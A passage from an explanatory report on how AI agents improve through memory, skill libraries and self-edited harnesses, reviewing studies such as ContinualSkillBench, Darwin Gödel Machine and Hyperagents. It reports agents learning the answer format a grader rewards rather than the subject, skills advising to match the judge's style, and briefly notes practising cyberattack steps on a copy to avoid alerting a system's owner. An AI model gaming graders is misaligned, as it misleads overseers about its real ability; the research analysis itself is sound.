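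GPT-4o improved despite its poor library. Its average gain in normalised reward was 0.077, compared with 0.058 for the much stronger Opus 4.7. This also suggests that most of the gain came from history and feedback, so the number of skills an agent has stored is a poor measure of what it can do.

### Did the agents learn the subject or the answer format?

An agent that sees its score after every task can learn which answer format the evaluator accepts. Results on the exact-match tasks, where a short answer has to be identical to the reference, suggest that this happened. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex got 32% of these tasks right when it started each one fresh and 86% when it did them in sequence. These percentages are consistent with 9 and 24 correct answers out of 28.

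The model probably already knew many of the answers and learned what form they had to take, since it is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from fewer than a hundred questions. Those 15 extra correct answers account for 0.15 of its 0.235 gain in raw reward in healthcare, the largest gain in the benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex made exactly the same jump when it kept its history but had no library.

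The skills contain a lot about format. Opus 4.7 wrote one for medical advice that includes vaccination schedules for several countries, but the instruction it marked as critical is to write the output file first, with a name that follows the benchmark's pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex's skill for financial tables includes a check for whether amounts are in thousands or millions, which is useful anywhere, but also a template for putting a vertical bar between two answers and advice to match the style the judge expects.

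Format probably doesn't explain all of the gains. GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy rose from 42% to 83% on numerical finance questions, where the evaluator extracts the number from the answer and allows a small error. Most of Opus 4.7's gain in healthcare came from open-ended questions, which a model graded against a list of criteria. Opus may have learned some medicine from the feedback, or it may have learned to write the kind of answer the grader rewards. Telling the fresh-start agent the expected format in advance would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark has no such condition.

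Guan and colleagues argue that a library of skills helps with strict formats. In five of six comparisons, agents with a library had higher exact-match scores than agents with only their history, and in the sixth they tied. But the scores imply that each lead was only one to three answers, for a total of seven out of 158. On the open-ended questions, the agents without a library did better in five of the six comparisons, perhaps because the skills kept the other agents to patterns that had suited earlier tasks.

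Whether a skill concerns the subject of a task or only its format matters for judging danger. Knowing where to save the output file for a benchmark is no use to an agent elsewhere, but learning to check its units slightly improves how it does many kinds of work.

### Testing skills before storing them

The agents in ContinualSkillBench could store any skill they wrote. If a library is useless because its skills are bad, testing each skill before storing it should help, and two systems from 2026 do this.

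In *Memento-Skills*, a model examines each failed attempt, decides which skill was most to blame and rewrites that skill's instructions or code. It then makes up a test case and runs the new version on it. If a judge rejects the result, the system restores the old version. The system also records how often each skill succeeds:

utility = successes / (successes + failures)

A skill that has worked twice and failed six times has a utility of 25%. Once a skill has been in use long enough and its utility is below a set threshold, the system stops patching it and either writes a new skill or rebuilds the old one using a different approach.

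The researchers let the system practise on one set of questions and then tested it on another. The control ran the same loop of retrieving skills, answering and receiving feedback, but never rewrote or added a skill. Both used Gemini 3.1 Flash:

| Test | Questions | Skills fixed | Skills rewritten and added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research and web tasks) | 65 | 52.3% | 66.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (sample of expert questions) | 342 | 17.9% | 38.7% |

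The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about 71 questions, far too many to be due to chance. The system started with 5 skills and finished its practice with 235, and it often reused a skill from one biology question on another. The gain on GAIA is only about nine questions. The researchers found that most of the skills the system had improved in practice were never used in the GAIA test, because the questions had so little in common. Either a few skills produced most of that gain, or part of it is luck.

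These results are more favourable to self-written skills than ContinualSkillBench's are, but the controls differ. The agent in the Memento-Skills control could not consult a full record of the practice questions, so the comparison doesn't show that skills are better than such a record. It also doesn't show that testing the skills helps, because the control switches off the rewriting, the new skills and the test all at once.

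Shang and Yang (2026) designed a much stricter test in *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents*. One frozen model, the curator, reads records of another frozen model's work and proposes a skill as a hypothesis. The hypothesis must specify which behaviour the skill should change, when the skill applies and what result would prove the hypothesis wrong. The system then runs the same tasks with and without the skill. The skill's net effect is b − c, where b is the number of tasks solved only with the skill and c is the number solved only without it.

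A candidate skill is first tested on 4 tasks of the kind it should help with and 2 of other kinds, to check whether it hurts performance elsewhere. The next stage uses 8 tasks of the first kind and 4 others, and the last uses 32 and 12. At each stage the skill must raise the success rate by at least 5 points with almost no losses on the other tasks. The curator also compares the agent's behaviour in the two sets of runs before it approves a skill. It keeps a record of rejected ideas so that it won't propose them again.

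Even this test lets some luck through. On 32 tasks, a gain of 5 points means two more successes than failures among the tasks where the skill made a difference. Suppose a useless skill changes the outcome of eight tasks, each equally likely to get better or worse. The probability of at least five improvements out of eight is 36%. The earlier stages and the curator's review will stop many such skills, but the curator can propose up to eight at a time. Shang and Yang calculate how likely luck is to produce each result,

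p = P(Binomial(b + c, ½) ≥ b)

but they only record this number and don't require it to be small.

On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the success rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 40.5% to 47.4% with the system's skills, and that of the larger Qwen3.6-27B rose from 61.7% to 65.7%. These are averages over three runs of 140 tasks. In the larger model's results by task type, 12 tasks succeeded only with the skills and 5 succeeded only without them. By the researchers' formula, chance alone would produce a split at least this favorable about 7% of the time.

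When Shang and Yang reversed 20% of the reports of success and failure that the curator received, Qwen3-8B still gained 7.1 points, so the procedure seems to tolerate unreliable feedback. But their main comparison doesn't include a version that stores every proposed skill, so it can't show how much the testing adds. For the same model and benchmark, they cite a gain of 7.8 points for ReasoningBank, which stores lessons without testing them this way. The set-ups differ, so the higher figure doesn't prove that ReasoningBank is better, but the comparison gives no sign that strict testing produces larger gains.

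How the agent received skills made a clearer difference. Qwen3.6-27B's gain fell from 4.0 points to 1.2 when every approved skill was in its context all the time. Its library also helped a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, which gained 5.7 points with no curator running, almost as much as it had gained from skills developed on its own attempts.

Strict testing takes many runs. A skill that goes through all three stages has to be tried twice on each of 62 tasks, and the testing requires a way to check which runs succeeded. An agent in the middle of one long task will rarely have 62 similar tasks to practice on. This kind of testing suits repeated work, or tasks for which an operator can build practice copies in advance.

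## What happens when an agent rewrites its own harness?

The strictest skill libraries keep a skill only if it improves results on practice tasks. Some researchers apply the same rule to changes in the harness. A harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can edit software can also edit the program that runs it.

### The search loop

A harness search starts with a working agent and a set of test tasks. The agent attempts the tasks, and the search program records its score and a log of each attempt. A model then reads the logs, looks for a weakness and changes the harness code to fix it. In the database task, for example, if long query results fill the context, the model might limit how many rows the harness displays. The search program scores the new version on the test tasks and chooses which version to change next. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

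Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design older than language models, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical agent, so current systems test each change instead. Forerunners of these systems include the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) and Automated Design of Agentic Systems.

A search can build each new version of the harness on the latest or the best one so far, but it can get stuck if a useful idea lowers the score at first. Alternatively, it can keep an archive of versions and branch from any of them, including ones that scored poorly.

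### A single line of edits

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always let the best version so far make the next edit. They measured "best" on each problem with a formula that also counts cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The formula strongly favours fast agents, because an agent that runs out of time gets only half of U. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 for correctness, 0.2 for cost and 0.125 for time, a total of 0.825. If it makes the same fix at the same cost but reaches the 300-second limit, it gets 0.35, hardly more than the 0.325 it would get for a wrong answer after 150 seconds.

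The starting agent had a shell, tools for opening and overwriting files, several sub-agents, and a second model that monitored it for loops and distractions. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for difficult reasoning. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000. The agent's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% at round 14, then fell to 51% at round 15.

The score rose unevenly. It barely moved for two rounds, reached 38% at round 4 and 47% at round 9, then dropped to 27% at round 13 before recovering. With only 50 problems, each score has a standard error of up to seven points, so the difference between 47% and 53% could be luck.

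The most useful edits were mundane. The agent wrote tools that let it change part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file. At round 9, it added a tool that parses Python code to find where a function or variable is defined. Robeyns and colleagues caution that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing.

A second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, produced little improvement. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, which already did well on such questions alone. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the steps the agent added to encourage reasoning sometimes interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning.

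### An archive of variants

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept every version that could still edit code. Their system picks the next version to modify at random, with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the version solves and n is the number of working versions already derived from it. A version that solves 50% and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it.

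The starting agent had only a shell and an editor that could show or overwrite whole files. In each round, OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a failed attempt and proposed one general improvement. The version of the agent chosen for that round then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make the change to its own code. A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. To save money, the system tested each version on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it could still edit code, and on another 140 only if it was among the best.

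The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In a cheaper run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used o3-mini to solve tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The agent gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing part of a file. It also began to make several attempts at a problem, learn from earlier ones, and have a model choose the best solution. Two of the edits that led to the final SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, initially lowered the score.

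Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the search with one part changed:

| Search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps an archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

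### Does an improved harness carry over?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the harness from the SWE-bench run also improved the scores of other models. On 200 tasks, o3-mini rose from 23.0% with the starting harness to 33.0% with the new one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting harness, so that harness was evidently limiting its performance.

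The harness from the Polyglot run transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Polyglot from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 32.0% in the original harness was already slightly better than o3-mini's score after 80 rounds of search. The harness from the SWE-bench run roughly doubled the Polyglot score, from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the Polyglot harness added only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

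Newer searches often separate the agent that edits the harness from the agent that uses it. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads earlier harness code, scores and logs before proposing a change. One of the resulting mathematics harnesses raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. Researchers used *AutoSaddler* (2026) to optimise a harness for Claude Opus 4.6, and the same harness improved the much weaker Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a tree search and reached an average score of 69.5%, 10.9 points above its starting harnesses and 4.0 above Meta-Harness.

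Whether these gains transfer to new tasks is less certain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object that earlier studies often searched for a better harness and reported scores on the same tasks. They split the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. On the final test, three models averaged 63.2% with either the starting harness or the evolved one. Each task is worth almost 3 points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement, but a gain as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's would have been obvious.

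### Do the gains compound?

Editing a harness is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding might also make better edits, and each improvement might make the next one easier. A more modest explanation for the gains is that both searches in 2025 started with a poor harness and brought it up to the standard of those engineers already build.

The edits favour the second explanation. Both starting agents had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, a limitation that hand-built agents such as SWE-agent had already overcome. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. But on Polyglot, its best agent far outscored Aider, a hand-built coding agent whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for a year.

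The two explanations also predict different curves. Suppose that every five rounds close a fraction r of the gap between the score s and a ceiling c set by the model's weights:

new s = s + r(c − s)

Let r be the share of the remaining gap to the ceiling that the agent closes every five rounds. If r stays the same, the gains shrink as the agent approaches the ceiling. If the agent gets better at improving itself, r should rise. The best score of Robeyns and colleagues' agent was 17% at the start and 38%, 47% and 53% after 5, 10 and 15 rounds. With a ceiling of 100%, r falls from 25% to 15% and then 11%. With a ceiling of 56%, r is 54%, 50% and then 67%, but the last figure is based on a gap of only 9 points. Neither ceiling gives clear evidence of acceleration.

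The run in which the starting agent made every edit tests this more directly. It achieved 19 of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24-point gain on Polyglot, so most of the improvement didn't require the agent making the edits to get better. The full system's extra 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot suggest that self-improvement helped. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the full system's lead there.

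But one early improvement to the editor could account for much of that lead. On SWE-bench, only 32.5% of the versions that the starting agent produced could still edit code (about 26 over 80 rounds), compared with 51.3% (about 41) in the full system. The full run also cost more than twice as much as this control.

A better test would freeze an improver after it has been improved and give it a new agent to work on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hyperagents* with a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit its own instructions and code for making improvements. They first ran it on two tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the resulting improver and gave it 50 rounds to improve an agent that grades answers to olympiad mathematics problems.

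The original improver's median gain on the grading task was zero, while the evolved improver's gain was large. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than the task-solving code transferred with it. Improvers from a Darwin Gödel Machine customised for the first two tasks gained almost nothing on the third. These results are good evidence that a frozen model can become better at improving agents in general.

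The starting point was again very low, though. The unimproved grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original improver usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds. The evolved improver had gained a persistent memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions, which an engineer might well have included from the start. On coding, making the improver editable brought no clear advantage. The new system went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain close to the original system's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that improvements can accumulate across runs, but say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

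Compounding also requires that more capable agents write better updates. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested updates written by seven models for the same three agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points. On SkillsBench, updates from the small Qwen3.5-9B added 3.8 points and those from Claude Opus 4.6 added 2.3. The writers could change only skills and, on one benchmark, prompts and memories, so a writer's ability might matter more for difficult changes to code.

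*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reports differences among five leading models that edited harnesses with a fixed testing budget. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of coding harness it worked in. This suggests that an agent's gains are less likely to compound without new weights, because an agent with a frozen model can improve only the harness.

### What is left to gain from a good harness?

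Searches sometimes find better harnesses than engineers have built. *AutoSaddler* reports a score of 47.5% on TerminalBench-2, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, which is 2.5 points above an expert-tuned harness. That gain is much smaller than the gains over the weak harnesses of 2025. In Lin and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, harness updates raised the score of the mid-level Qwen3-235B by up to 19.3 points but that of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 2.6.

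Very weak models, however, may fail to benefit even when they have plenty of room to improve. Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points, and Lin and colleagues found that it often didn't load the new skills or stopped following them partway through a task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar result from Continual Harness, a system that plays Pokémon games. Starting from scratch, the system closed most of the gap to an expert's harness, but the small Gemini Flash-Lite model stalled below 20%.

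Wang and colleagues found a larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, even though they began with a carefully designed harness. Their agent could revise its harness at any point during a game, within a budget of 2,000 actions. They varied which parts it could change:

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with a fixed harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
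| Memory only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and other harness code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With full access, Opus scored higher than with the fixed harness in 19 of the 25 games and lower in 4. The first row understates the original harness's performance because the researchers had switched off its memory updates. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer and still shows gains of 18 and 12 points. The agents wrote tools that helped them explore and work out the rules, such as one that compares successive frames of the game.

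So the gains don't always disappear once a harness reaches a professional standard. A general harness can't include tools for a game whose rules nobody has explained, but an agent can write those tools after playing the game. This is useful adaptation to one game, as Live-SWE-agent's is to one software problem, but it doesn't show that the agent is getting better at making improvements.

A better harness can also raise a score mainly by making the agent more reliable. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave agents repeated attempts at the same tasks. On LawBench, where agents identify the criminal charges in a legal case, an optimised harness raised the success rate on a single attempt by 25.1 points. But the number of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56 out of 100. The optimised harness solved 7 tasks that the original never solved,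 but failed every attempt at 4 that the original had solved.

In some cases, the new harness let the agent find information it had never found before. For one question about a film's producer, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for a name from the first result, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

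### The search needs a reliable score

When a search keeps the version of an agent with the highest score, that version can win by luck. Suppose fifteen edits have no effect, and every version has a 45% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The best of the fifteen versions will still score about 57% on average. Luck may also have raised the top score in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search on Polyglot. Its best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

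Larger tests reduce this error but cost more. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' set-up, running one version on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Optimising harnesses for cheaper models on narrower tasks costs much less. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes optimisation runs with a budget of $20 each, including the tests.

The search also requires a way to tell which attempts failed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnosed failures could read the benchmark's private tests and their results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no sign that the agents had memorised the answers, but real work rarely provides such detailed feedback.

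Wang and colleagues measured what happens without tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they let a model revise its harness over five rounds using only its own judgement of the logs. They compared this with attempting each task five times in the same harness and letting the model choose an answer:

| Method, without tests | Average of three models | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 75.3% |
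| Five rounds of harness changes | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Best of five attempts, chosen by the model | 72.3% | 79.2% |

The harness changes didn't help on average and apparently hurt GPT-5.4. Even when tests were available, the evolved harness averaged 69.7% on a single attempt, while five attempts in the original harness, using the tests to pick out any success, reached 82.0%. An operator with a fixed budget would have done better to spend it on more attempts.

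Some researchers are trying to do without a benchmark score, as in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), or to evolve the evaluator along with the agent. If a model evaluates the changes instead, its mistakes can lead the search towards ones that look good but don't work.

An agent in the middle of a real task has a harder problem than one on a benchmark. It usually has one task rather than sixty, may not be able to undo an attempt, and may learn only at the end whether it succeeded. The database agent can tell that a query ran without an error, but not whether it used the right price column. Practice tasks with known answers would help if the agent had time to build them and knew enough about the real task to make them realistic.

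Some tasks do provide frequent feedback while the agent works. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees when it finishes a level, and it can retry after a failure. Some steps in a cyberattack might also give clear feedback, since a login either works or fails, but repeated failures could alert the system's owner. An agent has a better chance of improving its harness if it can practice on a copy of its target rather than on the target itself.

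## How far can these gains go without new weights?

Notes, tools, skills and harness edits all improve an agent without changing its model's weights. In principle, these gains have no limit, because a frozen model that can read and write an external memory can carry out any computation. In practice, the limits are how reliably the model performs each step, how much each step costs, and whether the model identifies which parts of its experience are worth keeping.

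### What a frozen model with a memory can compute

A language model reads a limited amount of text at a time. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can't do some simple jobs, such as checking whether the brackets match in a text of arbitrary length. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that an external memory removes this limit. The proof uses an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged.

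In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical device with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time and a fixed table of rules. The rules use the machine's current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, which direction to move and which state comes next. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine, so anything that can imitate a universal one can run any algorithm. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

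A dictionary, which is a table of names and values outside the model, stores the tape, and each state has its own prompt. At every step, a small program fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol under the head and calls the model. For example, if the symbol is 0 in state A, the model follows the rule for that case and replies to write 0, move right and switch to state B. The program extracts these three changes by matching text patterns, updates the dictionary and fetches the prompt for state B.

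The machine's 15 states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29. Schuurmans ran all 29 prompts, and the model answered every one correctly. No other prompt can occur, and with randomness in the model's output switched off, the same prompt always gets the same reply. The model will therefore get every step right, however long the computation runs.

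A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), argues that the text-matching program weakens the result because it manages the exchange between the model and the memory. The paper also argues that a language model doesn't need added memory to be universal, though it accepts that such additions have practical benefits.

Neither result helps much in predicting what an agent will achieve. Schuurmans wrote the prompts by hand, and the model only had to follow them. To make the machine do something useful, someone would also have to put the right program on its tape, and the proof doesn't show that a model could find that program. Universality also doesn't distinguish weak models from strong ones, since any model that can follow 29 simple instructions qualifies.

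The proof also assumes unlimited memory and a model that never makes mistakes. Flan-U-PaLM came close to failing the second condition. Schuurmans couldn't get it to handle "if, then, else" instructions reliably and had to reduce them to "if, then". Some other models didn't work at all.

Small error rates matter in long runs. If a model performs each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. When p is 99.9%, the chance is 37% for 1,000 steps and about 1 in 20,000 for 10,000 steps. If the agent also checks its work and repairs 99% of its mistakes, it leaves one mistake in every 100,000 steps, and its chance of finishing 10,000 steps rises to 90%. An agent's ability to find its own errors can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in its accuracy.

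An agent with a shell can avoid many of these steps by writing a program and letting the computer run it. This takes far less computation, since an ordinary processor does a billion simple operations in about a second, while Schuurmans's machine needs a call to the model for each one. But the agent still has to choose which program to write. It also has to decide what to remember, whereas a Turing machine's rules specify exactly what to write and where to look. In the patient survival task described earlier, agents had all the earlier studies in their context and still drew the wrong conclusions from them.

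### Accumulated state compared with a newer model

We can judge the size of the practical gain by comparing it with the gain from switching to a newer model. ContinualSkillBench, the benchmark by Guan and colleagues in which agents work through 100 related tasks in each of five fields, includes results for GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.3-Codex, from 2026. The scores below average all 100 tasks in a field, on a scale from 0 to 1. "With state" means that the agent kept its history, feedback and skills from earlier tasks.

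| Field | GPT-4o, fresh start | GPT-4o, with state | GPT-5.3-Codex, fresh start | GPT-4o's gain as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.286 | 0.280 | 0.585 | −2% |
| Finance | 0.135 | 0.185 | 0.435 | 17% |
| Healthcare | 0.297 | 0.424 | 0.379 | 155% |
| Office work | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.718 | 16% |
| Mathematics | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.670 | 18% |
| Average | 0.210 | 0.279 | 0.557 | 20% |

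The last column divides GPT-4o's gain by the distance between the two models when both start fresh. For the averages, this is

(0.279 − 0.210) / (0.557 − 0.210) = 0.069 / 0.347 ≈ 20%

So accumulated state took the older model about a fifth of the way to the newer one. (Averaging the five percentages would give 41%, but only because the gap in healthcare is so small.)

In healthcare, GPT-4o with state did better than GPT-5.3-Codex from a fresh start. Most of GPT-4o's gain probably came from learning the answer format. Judging by its scores, it got 3 of the 28 exact-match questions right from a fresh start and 12 with state. Those nine extra answers account for 0.09 of its 0.127 gain. GPT-5.3-Codex also got many of these questions wrong from a fresh start and right with state. When both models have state, GPT-5.3-Codex leads in healthcare by 0.190, more than twice its lead when both start fresh.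 Without healthcare, GPT-4o's gain is only 13% of the gap between the two models.

The newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, also gains from experience, averaging 0.641 with state. Its lead over GPT-4o is 0.348 when neither model has state and 0.362 when both do, so experience didn't bring the older model any closer.

For two models of similar strength, however, accumulated experience can raise scores much more than choosing the better model does. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 0.552 from a fresh start, about 0.006 below GPT-5.3-Codex. Accumulated experience added 0.061 to Opus 4.7's score and 0.084 to GPT-5.3-Codex's, each more than ten times the gap between the two models.

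These figures are rough because Guan and colleagues give no margins of error. They may also understate what an agent can do at the end of a stream, since each average includes the first tasks, when the agent had little experience to draw on. The figures cover a hundred tasks, so they don't show whether a thousand would close more of the gap or whether the gains would level off, as they did in tests of agents that kept revising their memories.

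### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Researchers were estimating gains of this kind before agents could do much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and a model without that technique would need training with C′ to reach the same score. Then

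compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training the model with five times the computing.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from published papers. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3's training used about twenty times as much computing.

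But Toolformer's developers had fine-tuned it to use the tools, which changes the weights, and the same is true of most techniques in the survey. For frozen models, Davidson and colleagues could estimate only three gains:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 times as much in three examples |
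| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much |
| Running it as an agent that can use a memory and learn from its mistakes | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times as much |

The estimates are lower bounds, and Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single figure. A technique that matches the effect of ten times the training on one benchmark is also less useful than ten times the training, because more training usually improves a model at many tasks at once. Most agents can no longer get the full gains, because leading models already reason step by step and use tools without special prompting. A comparison today would therefore start from a much higher baseline.

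A 2024 METR study shows how much measured gains depend on the baseline model. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With a simple harness, the raw model succeeded on 5% of them, while the version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant succeeded on 30%. METR then tried to improve the harness by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Later, it also had the agent propose eight actions at every step and take the one a second model rated highest. Success rose from 30% to 38%, which was within the margin of error.

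Further training therefore added about three times as much as METR's work on the harness. Some of the harness's 8 points also depended on training, because METR had fine-tuned the second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. METR cautioned that the results were inconclusive and expected better methods to find larger gains. Its agents began every task afresh, so the experiment measured what engineers could add to an agent, not what the agent could learn over time. More time on each task wouldn't have helped much, since performance had levelled off before the 500,000-token limit.

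### One model in different harnesses

Newer studies test the same model in several harnesses. Like METR's experiment, they measure the effect of the software around the model rather than of its accumulated experience, but they show how much results can vary with the same weights.

The same model's score can vary widely with the harness it runs in. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper also cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on another set of software problems. By comparison, according to the paper, researchers often report a difference of 2 to 4 points between models as a meaningful advance.

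*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, with eight models, 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks. Each model worked once in Terminus-2, a general harness, and once in its own developer's harness. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

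That ratio depends on the models in the study, which ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. It would presumably be lower among leading models alone. The study also used only four harnesses, all competent, so it couldn't measure how much a bad one lowers scores. An average over 54 benchmarks also hides exceptional cases, such as the 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

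Changing the harness often affects an agent's reliability more than its best performance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares three models in three harness settings on 36 tasks in AI research and development, with three attempts at each task. When only the best attempt at each task counted, no model's score varied by more than 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores over all three attempts were more sensitive to the harness, and Kimi-K2.7-Code's average rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own harness. The models stayed in the same order throughout. These findings agree with the LawBench result in *Elicitation or Expansion?*.

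Stronger models may depend less on their harness, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and reports that models with higher average scores varied less in success across harnesses (correlation −0.73). This pattern disappeared when only full credit counted as success (correlation +0.16).

There is also no single best harness. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. An agent that adapts its harness to its own model and task could therefore do better than it would with a general harness, though a much stronger model would probably help more.

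### Long runs that combine the mechanisms

*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness that lets an agent use its context, memory, tools and skills together during a long run. The agent can save facts as memories, useful computations as skills, instructions to itself as prompt notes, and recurring divisions of labour as sub-agent descriptions. The harness adds these to the model's context at later turns, and the agent can keep some of them for future sessions.

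Pokémon games have become a popular test of such runs because they take a person many hours to finish. In March 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes a description of the harness. The model received a picture of the screen and information from the game's memory. Its actions accumulated in the context, and every 100 turns the harness replaced them with a summary. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised the first one's play and looked for hallucinations. Two other copies served as tools, one for finding paths and one for solving boulder-pushing puzzles.

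Zhang changed the harness during the first run whenever the agent got into difficulty. He then stopped changing it and started a new run in May. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, reports that the second run took 406.5 hours, about half as long as the first. The harness can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the second run used a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and much of the first took place before Zhang had finished his changes. He also designed the helpers himself, so the result shows little about what an agent can build on its own.

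A later race gives better evidence about new weights. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang describes having both models play the game in his harness. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four badges. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro was at least twice as fast.

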